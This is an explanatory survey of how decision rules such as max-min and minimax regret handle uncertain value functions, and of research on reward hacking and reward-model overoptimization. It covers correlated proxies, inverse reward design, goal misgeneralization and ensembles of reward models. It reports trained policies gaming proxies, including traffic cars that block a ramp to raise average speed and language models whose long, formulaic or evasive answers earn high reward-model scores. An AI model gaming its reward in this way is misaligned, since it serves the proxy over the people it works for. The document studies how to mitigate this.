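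Suppose she said she would take the certain $50,000, and now must choose between it and an 80% chance of $100,000. The gamble has a utility of exactly 0.8 under every admitted function, because we fixed the utilities of its two outcomes. The certain sum could have any utility from 0.75 to 1. Max-min therefore picks the gamble, which seems an odd result for a cautious rule. Minimax regret picks the certain sum, which is at most 0.05 worse than the gamble and could be up to 0.2 better.

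Max-min also picks the certain sum if we measure value in dollars. One version of Armbruster and Delage's method does this by scoring each option by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the person would find just as good. The certain $50,000 is worth $50,000 under every function, while the gamble is worth between $40,000 and $60,000.

Max-min chooses the option on which the value functions agree both times, but that option is the gamble on one scale and the certain sum on the other. The claim that max-min avoids disagreement therefore has meaning only after someone fixes a common scale, and if the scale is poorly chosen, max-min can select an option that few people would call safe.

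### Unknown rewards

Regan and Boutilier tested minimax regret on problems where the designers gave only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. If the minimax-regret policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function within those bounds.

The imaginary adversary in this calculation picks both a reward function and a rival policy, looking for disagreement between the rival's value and that of the policy f. This helps decide which reward to ask about next. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing questions. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest remaining range. The second is to multiply each range by how often f or the rival policy would collect that reward, then ask about the reward with the largest product. This ignores uncertainty that can't affect the decision.

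They tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Using regret and the weighted questions, they found a policy that was provably best after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the reward ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range cut the total width to 16%, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the disagreement in the original set did not affect which policy was best.

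The regret-based policies soon had better worst-case values than the max-min policies, even though only max-min is designed to maximize that value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the much more informative questions generated by the regret method. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, those questions covered 12% of the rewards, while max-min's covered 68%. This is good evidence for using regret to decide what to ask, but weaker evidence for using it when no one is available to answer.

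Regret has a similar use in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that should learn to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to that corner will do almost as well. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the training mazes. The corner-seeking mouse then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that accepts anything within 0.02 of the best average may produce it. This mouse will fail when the cheese is usually elsewhere.

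Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead have an adversary choose the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are mazes with the cheese outside the corner. If the mouse can see the maze, some policy is best in every maze and so has no regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible therefore loses at most 0.02 in any mixture of mazes. In their experiments, training on regret was more robust than training on a fixed mixture, though the mouse still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

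An adversary that minimizes the mouse's score can be less helpful than one that maximizes regret. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, every policy scores 0 there, and the adversary can keep choosing that maze even though the mouse learns nothing from it. Regret is also 0 in that maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret will choose other mazes. But maximizing regret assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual mazes, which is often where designers make mistakes.

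### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers how a robot should treat a reward function whose designer overlooked something. In its example, the designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function in a world of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava.

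Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a reward function if the behaviour it produced in her tests was good by her true standard. The probability is proportional to

exp(β × true reward of that behaviour)

where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Working backwards gives a probability for each possible true reward function. There was no lava in Alice's tests, so they provide no evidence about how she would value it, and the robot has to consider a wide range of rewards for lava.

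The robot's behaviour still depends on its decision rule. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. Alice's reward for a lava square could be anything from −10 to 10.

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −26 | −6 | 14 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Being uncertain about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot safe, since only max-min takes the detour. If all rewards in the range are equally likely, the direct route averages −6, so a robot that maximizes the average reward walks through the lava. Because the reward is a weighted sum, averaging over possible weights is the same as using the average weights, and the robot behaves as if it were certain that lava is harmless. Minimax regret also chooses the direct route, because that route can be at most 16 points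 worse than the detour, while the detour can be up to 24 points worse than the direct route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a risk-averse planner, which avoids routes whose reward is very uncertain. The planner reliably avoided lava in simple simulations where the robot could identify each type of ground. They also simulated a robot with two sensors that always agreed in Alice's tests. Later, the robot met lava that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took Alice's reward function literally might go there, while the risk-averse robot went to the real target, where the sensors agreed. The method also helped when the robot worked from raw observations with no label for lava, but it did less well when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

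The researchers acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. If Alice's tests contained no gold either, the table for gold would be identical to the one for lava. They suggest the robot should use its uncertainty to ask Alice questions. They also warn against expecting the method to work unless the set of possible reward functions includes a reasonable approximation to the true one.

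### When Nature is on our side

Some researchers treat Nature as a helper in what is called optimistic optimization, where Nature picks the member of the set that is best for the decision-maker. The rule is then max-max instead of max-min. The warehouse manager who believed demand would be between 60 and 140 would order 140 units, hoping to make $560, but would lose $240 if demand was 60.

*A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) compares optimistic and worst-case decisions with the ordinary method of maximizing the average over a sample. The unknown is a probability distribution, and a penalty applies when Nature chooses one that differs from the sample's. The paper shows that under fairly mild conditions, either some optimistic decision or some worst-case decision will do better on new data than the ordinary one.

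A little caution and a little optimism shift the decision in opposite directions along a line. Unless the ordinary decision is the best point on that line, one of the two shifts must improve the true expected reward, but the decision-maker may not have enough data to tell which. Optimistic decisions are also always more sensitive to errors in the model than the ordinary decision. Gotoh and colleagues therefore warn against judging decisions by their expected reward alone.

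With value functions, the optimistic rule picks B, and a longer search leads it to plans on which the functions disagree even more. This could make sense for a cheap experiment whose result would show which function is right, but it is hard to defend for an irreversible decision.

### When the set is too broad

The main drawback of max-min is that it may rule out every useful plan. Adding a function to V can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 under every function, and a typical useful plan has a 5% chance of scoring below 0 under any one function, independently of the others. With three functions, about 86% of useful plans still beat doing nothing in the worst case, but with 100 functions only about 0.6% do.

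A longer search can help, because out of a thousand useful plans, about six would pass all 100 functions, and max-min would choose one of them. But it helps only if different functions reject different plans. If V contains even one function that scores every change below 0, max-min will select doing nothing, no matter how many plans the program examines. The same thing happened with the rule that tested a policy against every reward function Bob could come to have.

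Designers can make a design less conservative by asking more questions or by using minimax regret, which *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) describes as an alternative to the worst case. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* instead takes a function near the middle of the set as the best guess and limits how far Nature can move away from it. A designer can allow for larger errors in one direction than in the other. This resembles the budget for uncertain coefficients, which Melvyn Sim, a co-author of the paper, helped to invent.

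Minimizing regret can lead to a plan that scores very badly under v*, as B does if v3 is true. Limiting Nature's choices has a different risk. The worst case then covers only part of V, so if v* is outside that part, the guarantee doesn't apply to it, even though the designers were right to include it in V.

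## Is the edge of a set of value functions easier to exploit than the edge of a set of parameters?

A long search can't break a worst-case guarantee if the set contains the truth, whether it is a set of value functions or of parameters such as demand. The two cases can differ only when the designers left the true value function or parameter out of the set.

In most problems, the edge of a set of value functions is easier to exploit than the edge of a set of parameters. An error in a parameter such as demand is a single number that affects every plan through a formula the designer knows. A value function can be right about nearly every plan and badly wrong about a few, and the optimizer can choose one of those few. There are exceptions, since some sets of parameters also allow large errors on a few plans and some sets of value functions rule them out.

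### Missing the truth by a little

The warehouse manager allowed for demand between 60 and 140 units. Suppose it turns out to be 40. Each unit of demand below 60 costs her at most $10 in sales, so her profit is at most 20 × $10 = $200 below the guaranteed figure, whatever she ordered. If she ordered 60 units, she makes $40 instead of the guaranteed $240. If she ordered 100, her guarantee was $0 and she loses $200.

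More generally, suppose that changing u by one unit never changes f(x,u) by more than L, for any plan x, and that the true value u* lies a distance ε outside U. Let u′ be the nearest member of U. Then

f(x,u*) ≥ f(x,u′) − Lε ≥ min over u in U of f(x,u) − Lε

The shortfall is at most Lε for every decision, so it doesn't matter how many orders a program compared before choosing one.

This only helps if L is small, and the usual max-min rule doesn't keep it small. Suppose the program can also sell contracts that bring in $1 each and pay the buyer $5 for each unit that demand falls below 60. The contracts never pay out within U, so a program that maximizes the worst case over U will sell as many as it can. Selling a million of them raises the guaranteed profit to $1,000,240, but the company loses about $4 million if demand is 59.

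With m contracts, L is 10 + 5m, and the search chose m. The program can therefore severely exploit the edge of a set containing one ordinary number if it can choose how sensitive its plan is to values beyond that edge.

A variant of robust optimization fixes this by limiting how fast results can worsen outside the set. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) call this a "controlled deterioration in performance" in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) defines the allowed deterioration as a sensitivity α times the distance from the set. If the manager had limited her losses to $50 for each unit of demand below 60, the program could have sold only eight contracts. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, apply the idea to sets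 of probability distributions, where the allowed deterioration depends on how far the true distribution is from the set.

### A separate error for every plan

A similar bound exists for value functions. If some function in V never overrates a plan by more than ε, the plan that max-min selects is worth at least its worst-case score minus ε. But this condition must hold for every plan the search could reach, and a function that matches the designers' judgment on the plans they have seen may still be far off on others.

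Suppose every plan is really worth 0. The designers admit k value functions, and each function scores each plan with an independent error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let Q(t) be the chance that one such error exceeds t. A plan scores above t under all k functions with probability Q(t)ᵏ, so among N plans we should expect N × Q(t)ᵏ to do so. The best worst-case score is roughly the t at which this number is 1:

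N × Q(t)ᵏ = 1

With a million plans and three functions, Q(t) must be 1/100, which makes t about 2.33.

| Admitted functions | Best worst-case score among a million plans | Among a trillion plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

(The average of the highest score is slightly higher than this t, which is why the optimizer's curse came to 4.9 for a million options.)

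Adding functions helps a lot, but a longer search can undo the benefit. With a million plans, going from three functions to six lowers the best false score from 2.33 to 1.28. Searching a trillion plans brings it back to 2.33. In general, squaring the number of plans cancels out doubling the number of functions.

Suppose we add one plan that is worth 2 and that every function scores correctly. With six functions and a million plans, max-min will usually choose that plan. With a trillion plans, it will probably choose a worthless one that scores 2.33, so the owners would have been better off with a shorter search. The bound for the manager's orders, by contrast, didn't depend on the number of options.

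The table is optimistic because it assumes that the functions' errors are independent, but the owners' profit and supply functions both relied on the same stock ledger. If all six functions have the same error, they are no better than one, and the best false score among a million plans is again 4.75. If half the variance of each error is common to all six, that score is about 3.0.

Large errors are also very rare on a bell curve. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t, for any t above 1. With N plans and k functions, the best false score is then N^(1/k). For a million plans, that is 1,000,000 with one function, 100 with three and 10 with six.

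The true function scores every plan at 0, so adding it to the set keeps every plan's worst-case score at or below 0, however many plans the program examines. It would take about 20 independent wrong functions to do as well against a million plans, and 40 against a trillion.

### Proxies that work on familiar behaviour

Real errors in value functions are neither independent nor spread evenly over plans. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic where a ramp joins a highway. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy. When people drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to raise average speed block the ramp, so traffic on the highway moves freely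 while the cars on the ramp never get onto it.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above 0. They calculate the correlation over pairs of situation and action, weighted by how often a reference policy produces them. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that would obviously give poor results, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

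Some earlier work assumed that the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, which would give the same kind of bound as in the manager's case. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this assumption fails in many realistic cases, because the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. An r-correlated proxy can also have such errors, as long as the reference policy rarely or never reaches the situations where they occur.

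They tested the definition in four realistic simulations and a small grid world. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down when a program optimized the proxy. In the traffic simulation, the resulting policy's true score was 25 times as bad as the reference policy's. When they added a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the score was half as bad as the reference policy's.

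### The worst reward that still correlates

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this definition into an admissible set of every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy. They normalize these functions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the best worst-case reward.

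The set is infinite, but a formula gives its worst member for any policy. It needs three quantities:

- w is how many times as often the new policy takes an action in a given situation as the reference policy does.
- g is the proxy gain, meaning how much higher the proxy reward is under the new policy, in standard deviations.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how different the two policies are. It is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy.

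If the new policy takes only actions that make up a third of the reference policy's probability, and takes each three times as often, χ² is 2. If those actions make up a sixth, and it takes each six times as often, χ² is 5.

Let P be the proxy, on the same scale. Any reward function in the set equals rP + √(1 − r²)E, where E is uncorrelated with P and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can also split the change in behaviour, w − 1, into gP and a remainder D that is uncorrelated with P. The average of D² is χ² − g².

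The policy's gain in reward is the average of (w − 1) times the reward, which comes to rg + √(1 − r²) times the average of DE. Nature can choose only E, and does the most harm by making it point exactly opposite to D. So

worst-case gain = r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues guarantees that the true gain over the reference policy is at least this much if the true reward function is in the set and the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

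Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2. If χ² is 5, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy. The earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues gives +0.19 and −0.43 in these two cases.

When g is positive, the guarantee is above 0 only if g² is greater than (1 − r²)χ², which with these figures means χ² must be below 2.8. The same rise in the proxy is therefore good evidence of a real improvement if the program changed familiar behaviour only modestly, but weak evidence if the program concentrated on a small part of that behaviour.

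The condition about new behaviour is essential because an action that the reference policy never takes has zero weight in the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation. A reward function can therefore give that action an arbitrarily low score and still belong to the set, so no finite guarantee is possible for a policy that sometimes takes it.

Rare actions are almost as bad. Suppose an action makes up one millionth of the reference policy's behaviour, and the proxy rates it as average. If r is 0.8, the action's true reward can be about 600 standard deviations below average. A policy that takes this action 1% of the time could therefore lose about 6 standard deviations of true reward.

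Strictly speaking, the program can't exploit this edge. The set allows any reward for unfamiliar actions, so coverage doesn't fail there, and exact max-min will avoid those actions completely. But it will also avoid good new ideas, and the program needs a way to identify which actions are new.

### Results in five simulations

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks where the proxy is known to mislead:

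| Task | What is wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|
| Traffic: self-driving cars merge with human drivers | It counts speed instead of commuting time |
| Pandemic: choose how strict a lockdown should be | It leaves out the political cost |
| Glucose: give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes | It counts the patient's costs instead of the health risk |
| Tomatoes: a robot waters plants on a grid | It adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler |
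| Chatbot: a language model answers prompts | It uses a reward model with 70 million parameters instead of one with 8 billion |

They compared max-min with the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Higher is better for all scores. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations and exclude actions the reference policy never took.

| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, penalty method | True reward, max-min | Worst case, penalty method | Worst case, max-min |
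|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min had the better worst case on every task, as it is designed to. It also beat the reference policy's true reward every time, while the penalty method fell below the reference on the pandemic task. But the penalty method earned more true reward in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot. The true reward is only one member of a very large set, and protecting against all the others can lower it. Some of those others match no one's views about lockdowns, such as the one that gives a worst case of minus five million standard deviations.

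The researchers also found a practical weakness. Both methods need the ratio w, which a program usually can't calculate exactly, so it trains a second network, called a discriminator, to classify whether a given action came from the new policy or the reference policy, and calculates w from the output. The original version of the penalty method trained the discriminator too little. On the traffic task, the discriminator's loss, a measure of its errors, stayed at about 1.4. A network would do equally well by always giving each policy a 50% probability, which produces a loss of 2 × log 2, or about 1.39.

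The program therefore identified unfamiliar actions poorly, and its traffic policy spent 0.038% of its time on actions that the reference policy never took. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator properly, this share fell to 0.018% for the penalty method and was 0 for max-min. On the tomato task, the figures were 0.025%, 0.003% and 0.001%, in the same order. The extra training increased the running time on the glucose task from 7 hours to 37. Liu and colleagues detected no unfamiliar actions on the glucose or pandemic tasks, but warn that the discriminator may have missed some.

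Even 0.038% matters if the reward for those actions could be anything. The set was the same before and after the extra training, so the fault lay in the penalty calculation. A max-min guarantee likewise requires the computer to find the true minimum over the set. A program that searches for high scores will also favour plans whose calculated minimum is too high.

The method also depends heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and used the worst-case returns to choose among them. They report the true reward for all nine values on every task except the chatbot, 36 settings in total. Only 13 of these beat the reference policy, and in traffic only 0.3 and 0.4 did. All the settings they chose were among the 13, so their way of choosing worked in these tests, but it doesn't measure the real correlation.

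### Is the difference one of kind?

A set of value functions can amount to a set of parameters. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Then only the weights are unknown, and the admissible set is an ordinary uncertainty set. If each feature is between 0 and 1, an error of ε in one weight changes any plan's score by at most ε, and the manager's Lε bound applies.

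Liu and colleagues trained a version of their method that relies on this structure. On the traffic task, it scored 0.20 under the worst weights for the proxy's features, compared with −0.06 for general max-min. When they calculated the worst case with the true reward's features, which include commuting time instead of speed, the structured version fell to −0.12, below general max-min, which stayed at −0.06. On the pandemic task, including the political cost lowered the structured version's score from 0.65 to −0.17, still above general max-min's −1.11.

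The Lε bound covers wrong weights, but not a missing feature. If no function in the set includes political cost, a plan can incur any amount of it without lowering its score. Factual models can have the same problem. The manager's profit formula leaves out how much weight the warehouse floor can bear, so overloading the floor would not lower a plan's calculated profit at any demand from 60 to 140. Robust optimization usually takes the formula f as known. If f is wrong, the error can differ from plan to plan, as it does with value functions.

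Operations researchers also use sets of functions, so the difference doesn't seem to come just from value functions being infinitely complicated when parameters aren't. A probability distribution is a function that gives each outcome a probability, and sets of distributions give useful guarantees because probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the manager's forecast puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place, it can misstate the expected profit of an order by at most 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest possible profits. For orders and demands of up to 140 units, that is 1% of $1,400, or $14.

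Now suppose a value function scores plans from 0 to 1 and is wrong about 1% of them. For a plan chosen at random, the expected error is at most 0.01. But the program may choose one of the plans the function gets wrong, and then the error can be as large as 1. The 1% error in the forecast concerns levels of demand, which the manager can't choose, while the error in the value function concerns plans, which the program does choose. The important difference seems to be whether the decision-maker can choose the cases where the errors occur, which is not the same as the difference between facts and values.

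Models of how an environment works are another factual example, like the range of demand that moved with the manager's price. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers programs that plan using a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. The paper calls a pair of models exploitable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. It proves that if a program can adjust its policy continuously, every pair of models is exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The same theorem applies to pairs of reward functions.

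By this test, facts are no safer than values, and in one respect they are worse, because errors in a model build up over time. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability at each step. A reversal of 10 points means that the model prefers one policy by 10 points when the other is really better by 10. The paper's simpler bound limits a reversal to 0.1 points if the program plans about 10 steps ahead, and to 10 points if it plans about 100. A reward function that is wrong by at most 0.001 per step could cause a reversal of at most 0.1 points over 100 steps.

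Reward functions, however, are less restricted. The paper shows that for any exploitable pair of models, one can construct a reward function that disagrees with the original about the same two policies. The converse does not hold. For example, if the reward depends only on which button a machine presses, two reward functions can disagree completely about the best button, but an error about the environment would make no difference.

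How a set treats things that nobody has checked also matters a great deal. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* applies Hansen and Sargent's method to rewards. The adversary chooses the probability distribution of an answer's reward, and incurs a penalty of β for each unit of relative entropy between that distribution and the designers' beliefs. If the beliefs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the adversary lowers the answer's score by σ²/(2β). Suppose the designers wrongly but confidently believe that a nonsensical answer deserves a 9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 1, the adversary lowers its score by only 0.005, so a search that finds this answer will keep it. At the other extreme, the set used by Liu and colleagues allows any reward for an answer that the reference policy would never give.

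*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a set of reward functions from people's demonstrations and requires them to put actions that no demonstrator took at a certain disadvantage. A program can still be wrong about such actions, but it no longer favors them when their value is uncertain.

### Can anyone check the set?

The manager eventually finds out what demand was. If it was between 60 and 140 on each of the last 500 days, and future days will be similar, she can be 95% confident that demand will fall outside this range on less than 0.6% of days. If demand often falls outside the range, she can widen it. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) points to a comparable result for sets of distributions, which can contain the true distribution with high confidence if the designer makes them the right size for the data.

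We don't get regular measurements of the true value function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the true utility of a chatbot's answers as something we never observe, and describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. Even if a reward model fits people's recorded choices very well, we can't infer from that fit what will happen when a program optimizes it.

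People can judge samples, though, and Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from true-reward labels for some of the reference policy's actions. With 100 labels and a measured correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. For a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, the guaranteed improvement could be from 0.02 to 0.35. With 10,000 labels, the interval for r narrows to between 0.79 and 0.81. Designers who are unsure can use the lower end of the interval, because the guarantee for a policy with a positive proxy gain rises with r.

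More labels of this kind don't help with actions that the reference policy never takes. Parameters can have the same problem, since a manager who has always charged $10 has no sales records for $20. But she could charge $20 for a week and count the sales, whereas if the owners tried a strange plan for a week, somebody would still have to judge whether the result was good.

The judge may be wrong, possibly in the same way as the value functions. In the chatbot experiments, the "true" reward is itself a reward model, only larger. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on this larger model for comparison, because they found that a program could hack it too if it optimized hard enough.

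Many mistakes in value functions are mistakes about facts, which people can check. A clerk can check the ledger by counting the pallets, and the traffic designers could have measured commuting times on the ramp. Some ordinary parameters, such as the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, are also very hard to check. Overall, values are harder to calibrate than demand, but the difference is one of degree, except when the judges have all the facts and still don't know what to think.

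Designers can at least choose which answers to sample. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a set of policies, one for each candidate function, and studies how to sample answers without neglecting any that these policies would give. It measures neglect by a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio, across all policies and answers, of how often a policy gives an answer to how often the sample includes it. The factor is infinite if the sample leaves out an answer that some policy would give.

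The best sample includes each answer in proportion to the highest probability that any of the policies gives it. If three policies would each give a different answer every time, the sample should contain a third of each and the coverage factor is 3, whereas if all three would always give the same answer, the factor is 1. Sampling this way concentrates the data where a search could end up, but it can't cover a policy that doesn't correspond to any function on the list.

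### If no value function is true

So far we have assumed a true value function v*, even if nobody knows it. But the owners' disagreement about profit and supply may have no correct answer. Even then, the guarantee for 50 spaces of medicine means that the plan will score at least 250 by the standards of anyone who holds one of the accepted views.

Coverage then means that V includes every view that ought to count. The warehouse's drivers, for example, have no function in V, so if making all deliveries at night raises profit and supply slightly, max-min will choose it regardless of the effect on them. A program can exploit this omission just as it exploited the double-counted ledger, even though the omission is not a factual error about the warehouse.

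The figure of 250 is harder to interpret. If the supply function gave 10 points per space instead of 5, max-min would choose about 31 spaces for medicine instead of 50. If one of the functions is true, the designers can at least try to estimate the others on its scale. Without a true function, no fact determines how many points of profit are worth a point of supply, and whoever sets the scales largely decides the plan.

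Comparing each option with the present arrangement avoids this problem. Suppose the warehouse now has 40 spaces for medicine. The owners could accept a change only if no function in V scores it lower than the present arrangement, and the units each function used would not affect the result. But as in Bob's case, they could then change nothing, because any other division of the space reduces either profit or supply.

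Values can also be incomplete because people have never thought about a case. For example, the program might propose to give the medicine away in return for a share of the town's land. The owners can't work out how to score this from their views on profit and supply, and several ways of extending those views to it may be equally reasonable. Coverage would then require V to include all of these extensions. They would give ordinary plans similar scores, but some would give the land deal a very low score, so max-min would probably reject it.

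In practice, designers write down only a few functions, and each one scores every plan, including plans nobody had in mind. If all of them rate the land deal highly, the program will choose it, even though a thoughtful owner could have found good reasons to object. The manager can learn from the sales figures that her range for demand was too narrow, but the owners would have to work out for themselves which objections are missing.

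## What happens when AI systems are trained against several learned objectives?

Developers of language models usually use reward models rather than writing value functions by hand, as the warehouse owners did. Researchers have run searches against single reward models and against groups of them. Taking the lowest score in a group helps when the search ends up at answers that the reward models score differently, but not when it ends up at answers that all of them score too highly.

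### From people's choices to a score

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question and a record of which answer people preferred. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

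Training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model could add 10 to its scores for every answer to a question and fit the data equally well. That is harmless with one model, but it can make the minimum of several models meaningless. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 14. The first model's score is always lower, so the second model has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The warehouse owners had the same difficulty putting profit and supply on one scale.

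Developers can search for high scores in two main ways. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N answers from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, in many small steps, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the new model and the original. Relative entropy also roughly measures how far a search has gone. For best-of-N, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

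### A rise and then a fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as a search for high-scoring ones continues. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then searched for answers that one small model scored highly, and scored those answers with the gold model.

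The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the relative entropy, the gold score for best-of-N closely followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large. If quality peaked at 19 answers, for example, the formula would put it back where it started at about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then made accurate predictions for searches of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d instead of d inside the brackets.

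Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its quality peaked at almost the same relative entropy. The penalty for departing from the original model did no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. It also cites later work that found a similar rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

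The mild form of the optimizer's curse can't explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, true quality would keep rising with the model's score, though more slowly. Real reward models must therefore make errors that are more extreme than normally distributed noise or that depend on the kind of answer.

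Because the search used only one reward model, the experiment doesn't show whether other reward models would have given low scores to the answers the search found. It also can't detect errors that the reward model shares with the gold model, since an answer that both models overrate counts as an improvement.

### Five reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Eisenstein and colleagues also studied ensembles, but used real human preferences for two of their three tasks.

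| Study | Reward models used in the search | Largest search | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Best of 60,000; reinforcement learning | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| Coste and colleagues | 5, differing only in random seed | Best of 12,500; 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning | A reward model with 7 billion parameters |
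| Eisenstein and colleagues | 5, drawn from 25 | Best of 64; reinforcement learning | A larger reward model, and a separate language model |

Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs at random, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-N, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented any fall in the gold score. The mean did so only when the labels were clean. Final scores exceeded the average for single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with mislabelled data. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times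 as large, which also lowered its performance.

Optimising the mean score probably led to answers on which the models disagreed, since using the minimum score or penalising variance prevented the fall in the gold model's score. But the setup favoured ensembles, because random mislabelling doesn't teach the models a consistent mistake, whereas real annotators might, for example, consistently prefer longer answers. The gold model also supplied the labels, so the results show how well five small models can stand in for a larger one, not for people.

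Eisenstein and colleagues examined how the members of an ensemble differ. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. On familiar data, all 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reinforcement learning moved toward answers that the reward models ranked even more differently, especially when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak.

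Ensembles reduced the damage, and worked better when their members differed in initial training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. None of these methods stopped the search from exploiting errors the members shared. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for quality made them too wordy. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every model gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the question.

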